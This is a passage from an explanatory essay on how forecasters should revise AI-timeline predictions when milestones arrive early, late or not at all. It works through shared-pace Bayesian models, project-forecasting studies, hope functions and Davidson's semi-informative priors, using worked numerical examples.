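The two project rules are the extremes of this model. With a weight of 0, the last term equals 1 and the formula reduces to the fixed-slip rule, T + (a − p). A forecaster who uses this rule assumes that s is zero, meaning there was never any doubt about the overall pace. With a weight of 1, the formula reduces to the proportional-slip rule, T × a/p, and the forecaster assumes that e is zero, meaning milestones never slip for reasons specific to them.

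No weight in the range keeps the target date unchanged after a delay. If the first milestone arrives in month 18, keeping the target in month 48 would require a weight of −0.45, but no values of s and e produce a negative weight. A forecaster who keeps the date needs a reason from outside the model, such as evidence that the milestone was not on the critical path.

Ottaviani and colleagues found that a formula of the same form, with a weight of 0.25, was the most accurate for projects at 25% completion.

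### The month-12 milestone again

With s = 0.4 and e = 0.3, the weight for one milestone is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09), or 0.64. If the milestone arrives in month 18 instead of month 12, the ratio of actual to planned time is 1.5, and its logarithm is 0.405. The posterior mean of the shared factor is 0.64 × 0.405, or 0.26, which corresponds to intervals about 1.30 times as long as planned. The remaining 36 months become about 47, and the median date for the target moves from month 48 to about month 65.

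The uncertainty around that date comes from the shared factor, whose posterior standard deviation is 0.24, and from the remaining interval's own error, whose standard deviation is 0.3. The combined standard deviation is √(0.24² + 0.3²), or 0.38. The middle 80% of a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side, so the 80% interval for the target runs from about month 47 to month 94. Before the news it ran from about month 27 to month 89, so the delay moved the early end about 20 months later and the late end only about 5.

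If the milestone arrives in month 8 instead, the ratio is 0.67 and the surprise is just as large in the other direction. The intervals shrink to 0.77 of their planned length, the median date for the target is about month 36, and the 80% interval runs from month 25 to month 53. Neither arrival should greatly surprise this forecaster, because month 18 is at the 79th percentile of the prior distribution for the first milestone and month 8 is at the 21st.

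The calculation treats the remaining 36 months as one interval with one error. If those months are instead three year-long stages with independent errors, some of the errors will cancel out. The median changes only slightly, to month 66, but the 80% interval narrows to months 51 to 88.

### More milestones, and milestones that share an error

The weight rises as milestones accumulate, because their individual errors tend to average out while the shared factor remains. It is 0.64 after one milestone, 0.78 after two, 0.84 after three and 0.88 after four. If all four intervals took 1.5 times as long as planned, the forecaster should expect later ones to take 1.43 times as long.

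Milestones that arrive on time are also evidence. If one of the four intervals took 1.5 times as long as planned and the other three went exactly to plan, the average log ratio is 0.10, and the forecaster should stretch later intervals by 9%. A forecaster who counted only the late milestone would stretch them by 30%. This mistake is easy to make because people notice and discuss surprises more than on-time arrivals.

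The rising weight depends on the errors being independent, and they may not be. Four milestones defined by scores on the same benchmark will all look late if the benchmark is unusually hard. If ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors, the weight becomes:

w = s² / (s² + e² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

With a correlation of 0.5, four milestones provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and their weight is 0.74 instead of 0.88. The weight can't exceed 0.78, however many milestones there are.

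That formula assumes that whatever the errors have in common does not affect the target, but sometimes it will. If all four milestones were late because one leading company had trouble with its data centres, and the same company is the most likely to reach the target, the common error belongs in the shared pace factor. Moving it there raises the weight to 0.95. The same correlation of 0.5 can therefore lower or raise the weight, and the forecaster can't tell which from the arrival dates without knowing why the milestones were late.

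Ordóñez Arízaga (2007) observed in a doctoral dissertation that many methods of assessing project risk ignored the large effect of correlation on predictions of cost and duration. In the shared-pace model, the weight for one milestone equals the correlation between its log ratio and that of any other interval. A planner who simulates a project's tasks as independent therefore assumes a weight of zero, perhaps without meaning to.

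### Why the same news should move people differently

Bayes' rule doesn't specify a prior, so two people can respond correctly to the same milestone and still move by different amounts. With the likelihood ratio of 2.5 from the fast and slow worlds, someone who was 90% confident of the fast world should drop to 78%, someone at 50% to 29%, and someone at 10% to 4%. All three divide their odds by 2.5, but the person who started at 50% moves the most in percentage points.

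Forecasters can also be right to revise in opposite directions, because a milestone that is late for one may be early for another. If a second forecaster had predicted the milestone for month 24 and the target for month 96, an arrival in month 18 would suggest faster progress than that forecaster expected. With the same s and e, the second forecaster should move the target forecast earlier, to month 78, while the first should move it later, from month 48 to month 65. The gap between their target forecasts shrinks from 48 months to 13.

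Lifland described a case like this in a comment on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, which discussed METR's 2025 finding that AI time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be hard to reach within a few years if the trend continued at that rate. With a doubling time of four months, closer to the recent pace, his model still usually put AGI after 2027, though it could be close. He wrote that Kokotajlo, who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, had lowered that figure a little and was right to. Lifland put the chance at 20% to 25% and thought he should stay about there. He suggested that anyone at 10% or less should probably raise their estimate.

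If people consider only two hypotheses and agree on the likelihoods, they must all update in the same direction. Lifland's pattern requires at least three hypotheses and evidence that favours the middle one. In the invented example below, the chance of AGI by 2027 is 80% if progress is quick, 20% if it is moderate and zero if it is slow. The time-horizon finding is twice as probable under moderate progress as under quick progress, and two and a half times as probable under moderate progress as under slow progress.

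| Prior chance of quick, moderate and slow progress | Chance of AGI by 2027 before the finding | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, 30%, 15% | 50% | 44% |
| 20%, 35%, 45% | 23% | 24% |
| 5%, 30%, 65% | 10% | 14% |

The finding is mainly evidence against quick progress for the first person and against slow progress for the last, who already thought quick progress was very unlikely.

Priors can also affect how people interpret a finding. Lifland noted that the change from seven-month to four-month doublings might be weak evidence of superexponential growth, in which each doubling tends to take less time than the one before. Someone who accepted that interpretation could reasonably count the change as evidence for AGI by 2027, while someone who attributed it to the small number of recent data points would not. The two would then have different likelihoods as well as different priors.

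Two forecasters may reasonably revise their timelines in opposite directions after the same news if they started with different priors. But a forecaster can use this explanation to justify almost any revision if nobody recorded the prior. The explanation can be tested only if the forecaster published their probabilities before the news.

### Bayesian forecasts of real projects

Engineers have built Bayesian methods for forecasting when projects will finish, mainly to improve forecasts made early on, when a project has produced little data. Gardoni, Reinschmidt and Kumar (2007) described an early one in *A Probabilistic Framework for Bayesian Adaptive Forecasting of Project Progress*. *Earned Schedule Formulation Using Nonlinear Cost Estimates at Completion* (2017) lists it among several attempts to fit the S-shaped curve of a typical project's cumulative spending, which rises slowly, then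 quickly, then slowly again.

Kim and Reinschmidt (2009), in *Probabilistic forecasting of project duration using bayesian inference and the beta distribution*, used the original estimate of a project's duration as the prior and updated it with each report of actual progress. They found that their forecasts were much more accurate early in a project than those from earned value or earned schedule, and that they were as accurate as forecasts from the critical path method, which requires detailed data on every task.

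A year later they published another version in *Probabilistic forecasting of project duration using Kalman filter* (2010). A Kalman filter uses noisy measurements to track something that changes over time. Here it tracks how far a project is behind schedule and how fast that gap is growing. At each report, the filter projects both numbers forward from the previous report, compares the projected gap with the one the manager has measured, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The fraction it moves, called the gain, plays the same role as the weight in the shared-pace model. A manager who trusts the measurements sets a low measurement error, which makes the gain larger.

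Unlike the shared-pace model, the filter also allows the underlying pace to drift. All milestones count equally, regardless of order, when the pace is constant, but drift makes older ones gradually less relevant. With e = 0.3 and a drift of 0.2 between consecutive milestones (in standard deviations of the log pace), the latest milestone eventually gets about 48% of the weight and the one before it about 25%. A forecaster who allows for drift never becomes certain of the pace, however many milestones arrive. A drifting pace probably suits AI better than a constant one, since spending and methods can both change a great deal within a year.

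Kim and Reinschmidt demonstrated the filter on two real projects. *Using Monte Carlo Simulation to Evaluate Performance of Forecasting Models* (Ead, 2020) tested it on simulated projects. Ead generated 50 random construction plans of 6 to 30 work packages and ran each 10 times. In each period, a project's performance was in one of four states, from outstanding to poor, and it moved between them at random. Both earned-schedule rules beat the Kalman filter overall. These are the average errors for the plans with the simplest task networks.

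| Method | First fifth of the work | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slip | 9% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Proportional slip | 12% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Kalman filter | 14% | 13% | 10% | 7% |

Ead reasonably concluded that testing a method on a handful of finished projects is unreliable, but the simulation also has a weakness. How well early performance predicts later performance in the simulation depends on the probabilities Ead chose for moving between states, and real projects may behave differently. Ead counted managers' decisions as a flaw in data from real projects because they change the outcome, but a forecaster of real projects has to predict the outcome with those decisions included. The result also applies to only one set-up of one filter, whose measurement error is left to expert judgement. Ead did not test the 2009 method.

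The comparison between the two slip rules is more useful for timelines. In Ead's simulations, fixed slip was more accurate at the start, and proportional slip was more accurate once about 30% of the work was complete. A forecaster following the shared-pace model would make the same shift, because the weight rises as evidence accumulates. On the real projects from Ghent, fixed slip was more accurate on average across all stages, perhaps because real managers correct delays and the simulated managers could not.

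Ruggeri (2016), in *A Bayesian approach to improving estimate to complete*, reported that a Bayesian model forecast the final duration and cost of three large oil and gas projects more accurately than earned value did. The model combines experts' opinions, data from past projects and the current project's performance. *Integrating risk assessment and actual performance for probabilistic project cost forecasting* (2015) presents a Bayesian cost model with an explicit correlation between past and future performance. The two most common earned-value formulas for cost are special cases of this model, just as fixed slip and proportional slip are special cases of the shared-pace model.

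These studies support the general form of the Bayesian calculation more than any particular version of it. The people who reported the largest gains had usually developed the method themselves and tested it on very few projects. The results give no evidence that a Bayesian forecast with badly chosen inputs will beat a simple rule.

### Choosing s and e for AI

Nobody has measured s and e for AI milestones, so the values of 0.4 and 0.3 are only illustrative. The table shows how the answer changes with other values if the milestone due in month 12 arrives in month 18.

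| s | e | Weight | Median target | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.10 | Month 55 | Months 35–102 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.31 | Month 59 | Months 44–81 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.31 | Month 59 | Months 35–116 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.64 | Month 65 | Months 47–94 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.88 | Month 69 | Months 57–85 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.88 | Month 69 | Months 48–105 |

The median depends only on the ratio of s to e. Doubling both leaves the median at month 59 but makes the interval more than twice as wide. Across the table, the median varies by 14 months, which is small compared with the width of any interval. Two forecasters who disagree about s and e might therefore give noticeably different medians after a late milestone and still have largely overlapping forecasts.

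The forecaster's published distribution can help estimate s. In August 2026, Lifland's 10% date for AC was 10 months away and his median was 41 months away. A lognormal curve through those two points has a standard deviation of about 1.1, compared with 0.5 for a single interval when s = 0.4 and e = 0.3. But some of Lifland's uncertainty is about how capable an AI must be to qualify as an AC, and an earlier milestone may reveal little about that. A wide distribution for the target shows that s and e can't both be small, but not how to divide the uncertainty between them.

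Past forecasts offer another guide to s. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, with a range of 58% to 66% across different ways of combining the measures. At 65% of the predicted pace, intervals take 1.54 times as long as predicted. This is a log ratio of 0.43, or about one standard deviation if s is 0.4. But the scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so they should have expected some shortfall, and the surprise relative to those medians was smaller. A single case is also weak evidence about s. Even taken at face value, a log ratio of 0.43 is compatible at 80% confidence with any value of s from about 0.26 to 3.4.

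Measurement accounts for part of e. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that different conventions for timing the humans who set the baseline could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. A factor of 1.25 or a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If horizons double every four months, a change of that size means an AI crosses a threshold about 1.3 months earlier or later.

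For a milestone predicted a year ahead, an error of 1.3 months is a log ratio of about 0.1. If e is 0.3, errors of that size account for only about a ninth of its variance. For a milestone predicted three months ahead, the same error is a log ratio of 0.36, which is larger than e. Short intervals therefore need a higher e, and a forecaster should be slow to stretch a ten-year timeline because a quarterly prediction was off by a few weeks. The choice of timing convention cancels out if the forecast and the result use the same one, but a correction that affects recent models more than old ones changes the trend itself.

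Small samples add more noise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading AIs' horizons rose from one hour to four, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks. If an AI succeeds on half of such tasks, its measured success rate on a sample of 14 has a standard error of 13 percentage points. METR's estimates also draw on tasks outside that range, which reduces the error but makes the result depend more on the shape of the curve METR fits.

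The largest part of e probably comes from differences between the capabilities. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* gives the example of someone looking at AI test scores in 2013, who might have estimated the speech-recognition scores of 2015 but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. The more an intermediate milestone resembles the target, the lower e should be. A late result on hour-long coding tasks is better evidence about day-long coding tasks than about the ability to choose good research questions.

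Bell curves may also be the wrong shape. In this model the weight is the same whether a milestone takes 10% longer than planned or three times as long. If one-off events such as a lawsuit or a fire occasionally cause enormous delays, a very late milestone is more likely to reflect such an event than a very slow overall pace, and the weight should fall as the delay becomes extreme. If the forecaster thinks the overall pace could differ drastically from the plan but individual milestones seldom stray far from that pace, the weight should rise as the delay grows.

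A forecaster who finds s and e too abstract can choose the weight directly. Before the milestone is due, they can ask how much longer than predicted they would expect the next interval to take if this one took 50% longer than predicted. An answer of 50% means a weight of 1, zero means a weight of 0, and 20% means a weight of 0.45. Writing the answer down in advance also makes it harder to dismiss the milestone as unimportant if it arrives late.

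## Updating while a milestone is overdue

The shared-pace calculation starts from the date a milestone arrived. Until the milestone arrives, the forecaster knows only that it hasn't. That is still evidence, and it gets stronger as the months pass.

### Deleting the dates that have passed

With F(t) again standing for the forecaster's original probability of arrival by date t, the chance that a milestone still missing at t arrives by some later date D is:

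P(arrival by D | none by t) = (F(D) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The forecaster removes the probability assigned to dates that have passed, then scales up the rest so that it adds up to 100%. The remaining dates keep the same chances relative to one another.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, at 8% for each year, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. If five years pass without it, 60 of the original 100 percentage points remain, 40 of them on the next five years. The chance of arrival within the original window has then fallen to 40/60, or 67%, while the chance for the next year has risen to 8/60, or 13%.

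| Empty years so far | Arrival within the original ten years | Arrival in the next year | Arrival later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% | 20% |
| 2 | 76% | 10% | 24% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 33% |
| 8 | 44% | 22% | 56% |
| 9 | 29% | 29% | 71% |

The median date is initially year 6.25. After five years without the milestone, it has moved to year 8.75. After seven and a half years, it moves past the end of the window, to a date that depends on where the forecaster put the other 20% of the probability. If most of that 20% was on "never", the forecast soon has no median date.

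An overdue milestone also pushes back the forecasts for later ones. In the running example, with s = 0.4 and e = 0.3, the first milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by month 12. If month 12 ends without it, its median moves to about month 17. The target's median moves from month 48 to about month 64, because the shared pace is probably slower than planned. That is almost as large a shift as if the milestone had arrived in month 18. If the milestone then arrives in month 13, the target's median drops back to month 51. A forecaster who waits for the arrival before revising may therefore spend months with an out-of-date forecast.

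### The hope function

It can seem contradictory to grow less confident that something will happen and more confident that it will happen next year. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, tested whether people could do both. In one of their problems, an assistant leaves a letter in one of a desk's eight drawers 80% of the time and somewhere else 20% of the time. If L is the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number already found empty, the two "hope functions" are:

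Long-run hope (the letter is in the desk) = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

Short-run hope (the letter is in the next drawer) = L / (n − iL)

After four empty drawers, long-run hope has fallen from 80% to 67% and short-run hope has risen from 10% to 17%. A second problem with the same structure was about waiting for a late-night bus that might have stopped running.

Of 61 American students, only 12 got both directions right, and none gave a correct set of numbers. Two-thirds of the answers held one of the probabilities constant. Some students insisted that the letter still had an 80% chance of being in the desk, while others subtracted each empty drawer's 10 percentage points. In the ten-year forecast, the first mistake leaves the chance of arrival within the window at 80% after five empty years, which is too high, and the second lowers it to 40%, which is too low. Falk and colleagues suspected that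 introductory statistics courses were partly to blame. Students learn that past coin flips don't affect the next one, and some wrongly concluded that an empty drawer carries no information.

Students did better when the researchers replaced "somewhere else" with two locked drawers, so that they could count ten equally likely places. A third of a new group solved this version, though none of them then solved the bus problem. The same method works for milestones. If a forecast gives a milestone an 8% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, the remaining 20% chance of "later or never" can be counted as two and a half extra years. After five years without the milestone, 7.5 equally likely years remain. Five of them are inside the ten-year window, so the chance that the milestone still arrives within it is 5/7.5, or 67%.

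### When the remaining wait shrinks or grows

A milestone's hazard rate is the chance that it arrives in the next short period, given that it has not arrived yet. In the ten-year example, the hazard rate rises from 8% in the first year to 29% in the tenth. Other forecasts imply a constant or falling hazard rate, so the same time without the milestone has a different effect on how much longer the forecaster should expect to wait. All three forecasts below start with a median wait of 20 years.

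| Hazard | Forecast | Median wait at the start | After 10 empty years | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.4% every year | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Rising | A bell curve centred on year 20, with a standard deviation of 5 years | 20 years | 10 years | 3.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Falling | 1 in 21 for the first year, 1 in 31 after ten empty years, 1 in 41 after twenty | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | 50 years |

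If the hazard is constant, it is consistent to keep forecasting that a technology is twenty years away, though people often mock such forecasts. Someone could have said "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 without changing their mind or making a mistake, but only if they were certain of the 3.4% annual hazard. At that rate, the chance of 60 years passing without the milestone is only one in eight, so anyone with doubts about the rate should have lowered it and started to forecast more than 20 years.

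A forecaster who confidently named a date can't defend saying "another twenty years" in the same way. On the bell curve, someone who reaches year 20 without the milestone should expect it within a few years, and the chance of waiting 20 more is about 1 in 16,000. Predicting another twenty years would mean abandoning the original forecast. They should probably do so by year 30, since the curve gave only a 2% chance of a wait that long.

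This assessment is impossible when a forecast has no date, because the milestone can never become overdue. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, quotes an example in its 2016 review of early AI forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future".

For the mean wait, a simple equation shows which way it will move:

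Yearly change in expected remaining wait = hazard rate × expected remaining wait − 1

Each year that passes without the milestone takes one year off the expected remaining wait, but learning that it did not arrive adds the annual hazard multiplied by the expected wait. If the hazard is 5% and the expected wait is 20 years, the two effects cancel. If the expected wait is 30 years at the same hazard, because much of the probability is far in the future, the expected wait is growing by half a year per year.

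Under a single forecast, the expected wait can shrink at first and then grow. On the lognormal curve with a four-year median and σ = 0.8, the median remaining wait falls to 2.8 years after three years without the milestone, then rises to 3.3 years after eight and 4.4 after sixteen.

The direction of the update also depends on whether failures rule anything out. A sober person trying keys in the dark sets aside each one that fails, so the next is more likely to work. Falk and colleagues pointed out that a drunk may try the same key twice, and then each failure lowers both the chance that the next try will work and the chance that any key will. Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of being possible and, if it is, a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. After five years without it, the chance that it is possible has fallen to 70%, and the chance that it arrives in the next year has fallen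 from 8% to 7%. So a forecaster who expects the yearly chance of arrival to rise needs a reason to think researchers are getting closer or running out of wrong answers.

### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. The answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2). If something has failed to happen n times in a row, the same rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next trial, as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before starting to count.

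In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the usual starting date for AI research. By 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gave it a 1 in 66 chance of arriving the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

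Davidson thought those figures were much too high because of the probability the rule starts with. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) likewise warned that using days instead of years could lead to fairly different conclusions. But trial length matters mainly at the beginning. After 64 years without AGI, monthly and yearly trials both give a 20% chance by 2036.

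### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule and replaced its starting point. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, 1/N, which is the chance of success on the very first attempt. They also choose a number of "virtual successes", v, which controls how much each failure lowers the estimate. After n failures:

Chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

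With N = 2 and v = 1, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson usually used v = 1, which makes the median number of trials until success N − 1. If N = 100 and v = 1, a hundred failures lower the chance of success on the next trial from 1/100 to 1/200. With v = 10, they would lower it only to 1/110, as if the forecaster had been nearly sure of the rate from the start.

In "Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines", Tom Davidson used comparable achievements to estimate the first-trial probability, which is the chance that researchers would develop artificial general intelligence in the first calendar year of trying. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and completed, which took a median of 75 years, and he allowed for having picked successes. He also considered open mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year.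 He thought all his comparisons were weak, and favoured a probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

The effect of 64 years without AGI depends heavily on that choice. The table shows the chance of AGI within the next 16 years, first before any failed years and then after 64 of them. The second figure is the chance of AGI by 2036.

| First-trial probability | Within 16 years, before any failures | Within 16 years, after 64 failures |
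|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Someone who always thought AGI would take centuries learns almost nothing from six decades without it. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by then well below 5% must have believed from the start that building it would be extremely hard.

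### What counts as a trial

A calendar year is a strange unit for a field whose resources have grown so much. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial in two other ways, as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI and as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far.

| One trial | Chance of AGI by 2036 (central estimate) | Range |
|---|---|---|
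| A calendar year | 4% | 1–10% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 8% | 2–15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 15% | 2–25% |

The researcher-year figure is higher because AI was growing faster than most fields. Davidson set the chance per trial so that researcher-years and calendar years would give the same answer for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so AI went through trials faster. For the computing figure, he also assumed rapid growth, with the largest training run by 2036 costing between $100 million and $100 billion. He weighted the three definitions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

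One objection is that the early failures were not real attempts. If no 1960s computer could have run an AGI, the failure to build one then is no evidence about how hard it is to build on modern machines. Davidson partly accepted this and tried counting failures only from 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 per year, the later start raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. With a high first-trial probability and trials based on computing power, the chance reaches 28%.

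A deeper objection is that an invention needs a series of earlier advances, and its chance of success is close to zero until those exist, so the chance isn't the same on every attempt. Davidson simulated a version of the model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After about 50 years, this yearly chance is within a factor of two of the one in the simple model, provided both models give the same chance of success in the first century.

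His result holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about that and listed the omission as a weakness. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were still far from AGI. By 2026 the omitted evidence suggested they were too low. In August 2026, Lifland gave AC, a narrower milestone than AGI, a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030. Davidson's figures are now mainly useful for showing how little a forecaster can conclude just from a milestone's long absence.

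### Soon or much later

Many forecasters have two quite different stories in mind. For example, a milestone might need only more of what companies are already doing, and so come soon, or it might need a discovery that nobody knows how to make. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to the first story, with arrival equally likely at any time in the next four years, and 30% to the second, with a constant hazard of 3.4% a year.

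| Empty years so far | Chance that the "soon" story is right | Median arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | Year 2.7 |
| 1 | 64% | Year 3.2 |
| 2 | 56% | Year 3.7 |
| 3 | 39% | Year 8.6 |
| 4 | 0% | Year 24 |

For two years the median slips by about six months a year. It then jumps by five years in the third year and by more than 15 in the fourth. These jumps follow exactly from the original forecast, though to an outsider the forecaster would seem to have lost confidence in it. The small early slips are a poor guide to how far the median moves when the window closes. A realistic "soon" scenario would have a tail of its own, which would make the jump less abrupt.

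Davidson applied the same reasoning to his own models. He gave several of them initial weights, then updated on the absence of AGI. The models that had assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020 lost the most weight. This pulled the highest estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 down towards 5–10%, except where the count started late.

When a milestone hasn't arrived, its absence is much better at ruling out fast hypotheses than at choosing between slow ones. The writer Gwern's notes on AI forecasting, added to an online copy of the chapter by Falk and colleagues, quote a calculation from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). If AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability of 56 years without it would be only 0.3%. At 1% a year the probability is 57%, and at one in a million it is almost 100%. Those 56 years therefore nearly eliminate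 the 10% rate, but favour one in a million over 1% by less than two to one. After a missed window, a forecaster's new date depends mostly on the late tail of their original distribution, which they may have given little thought.

Continued investment in an overdue milestone doesn't show that "soon" is still a plausible forecast. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who can invest in several projects, at most one of which will work. In the model, if the search is worth starting, it is best to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed.

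### When silence is weak evidence

AI forecasters often learn little from the mere fact that a milestone hasn't arrived, because they can watch time horizons, benchmark scores and uplift while they wait. Similarly, a traveller who sees on a live display that the bus is ten minutes away learns nothing from five minutes without one. With no display or timetable, the traveller would learn something from every minute without a bus.

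Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between a fast world, where time horizons double every four months and AC has a 5% chance of arriving in the next year, and a slow world, where they double every seven months and the chance is 1%. A year without AC lowers confidence in the fast world only from 50% to 49%. Over the same year, though, horizons should have grown eightfold in the fast world and 3.3-fold in the slow one. If measurements are typically off by half a doubling, a measured eightfold rise is 27 times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. By itself, that result would raise confidence in the fast world from 50% to 96%, while a 3.3-fold rise would lower it to 4%.

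The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* projects from METR's time horizons and related measures that AI will cross human-level performance around the early end of the author's range. That forecast would change little after a year without human-level AI, but a lot after a year in which the trend flattened. A forecaster who has already moved AC later because the trend flattened should not move it again by the full amount when AC fails to appear, because both observations largely reflect the same slowdown.

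Secrecy weakens the evidence further, because a company may have reached a milestone without announcing it. If announcements lag by six months, five years without an announcement rule out arrival only in the first four and a half. In the ten-year example, the chance of arrival within the window is then 69% instead of 67%.

The milestone's continued absence becomes strong evidence again if the indicators reach the level at which the forecaster expected it to arrive. Slow progress can't explain the delay at that point, so either the milestone requires more than the forecaster assumed or the indicators were measuring something else.

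## Faster progress, an easier milestone or a poor indicator

A milestone may arrive early because AI is progressing faster than the forecaster thought, because the milestone was easier than it looked, or because AI companies trained their models specifically for it. It may also have had little to do with the target capability. The date alone isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, but they have very different implications for the target.

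### Explaining away

Faster overall progress brings forward both the milestone and the target, while training aimed at the milestone brings forward only the milestone. When a milestone arrives early, evidence for one of these causes weakens the case for the other, which statisticians call explaining away. For example, a wet lawn suggests that it rained overnight. If the owner then notices that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, though it may still have rained.

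The shared-pace model already allows for causes that affect a single milestone, but it treats every milestone as a stage that must be completed before the target can be reached, so an early finish always brings the target forward. Many AI milestones aren't such stages. Companies don't have to reach a particular benchmark score before starting their next piece of work, so a score that comes early for reasons specific to that benchmark doesn't necessarily bring the target forward.

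Developers can easily aim at a well-known measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's tasks that take people between one minute and 16 hours come from HCAST, a collection whose task descriptions are all public. Most of those that take between 1.5 and 3.5 hours involve cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering. A company could buy or generate similar tasks and train on them, and the time horizon would then rise faster than general ability. This would not necessarily be cheating, since customers also want AIs that are good at this work.

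A backlog of unapplied research can also produce a sudden advance. In November 2026, METR reported an acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that two years of research then took effect at once. If so, the pace should fall back when the backlog runs out, and anyone who extrapolated from the jump would predict dates that are too early.

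### An early milestone with three explanations

Suppose again that a forecaster expects a milestone in month 12 and the target in month 48, but the milestone arrives in month 8. This time the milestone is a benchmark score that nothing else depends on. As before, luck typically shifts a milestone's arrival by about a third. The forecaster considers three explanations for the early arrival.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of arrival in month 8 | Probability afterwards | Target |
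|---|---|---|---|---|
| All progress is 1.5 times as fast as planned | 10% | 17% | 14% | Month 32 |
| The milestone alone was easier, or developers aimed at it | 40% | 17% | 57% | Month 48 |
| The plan was right, and the milestone was early by chance | 50% | 7% | 29% | Month 48 |

Weighting the target dates by the updated probabilities gives month 45.7. The milestone came four months early, but the target date moves by only a little over two months. The proportional-slip rule would have moved it by 16 months.

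The first two explanations predict an arrival in month 8 equally well, so the date can't help the forecaster choose between them, and the second is still four times as likely as the first. Other evidence can help. Suppose the forecaster learns that developers trained on tasks very similar to the benchmark, which is three times as likely under the second explanation as under either of the others. The probability of faster general progress falls from 14% to 7%, and the forecast for the target moves back to month 47. Faster progress remains possible because developers might also train this way in a fast-moving field.

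### The same calculation for a late milestone

If the milestone arrives in month 18 instead, general progress may be slow, in which case the target is due in month 72. Or the milestone may have been harder than it looked, companies may have neglected it, or the test may have understated what the AIs could do. With the same starting probabilities, the chance of slow general progress rises from 10% to 14%, and the target moves about three months later, to month 51.

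But the starting probabilities should probably be different for a late milestone, because companies often aim at a famous benchmark and have little reason to avoid one. If the forecaster assigns only 20% to a cause specific to the milestone and 70% to chance, the probability of slow progress rises to 17% and the forecast for the target moves to month 52, which is still a smaller delay than the milestone's six months.

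In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that he had thought progress in 2025 might be very fast, possibly reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Greenblatt could have attributed the gap to METR's tasks, but other evidence also suggested that progress was slower than in that scenario. Companies had greatly expanded their training, and no very large jump had followed. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up, but by much less than in the scenario he had considered.

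### What people expected chess to require

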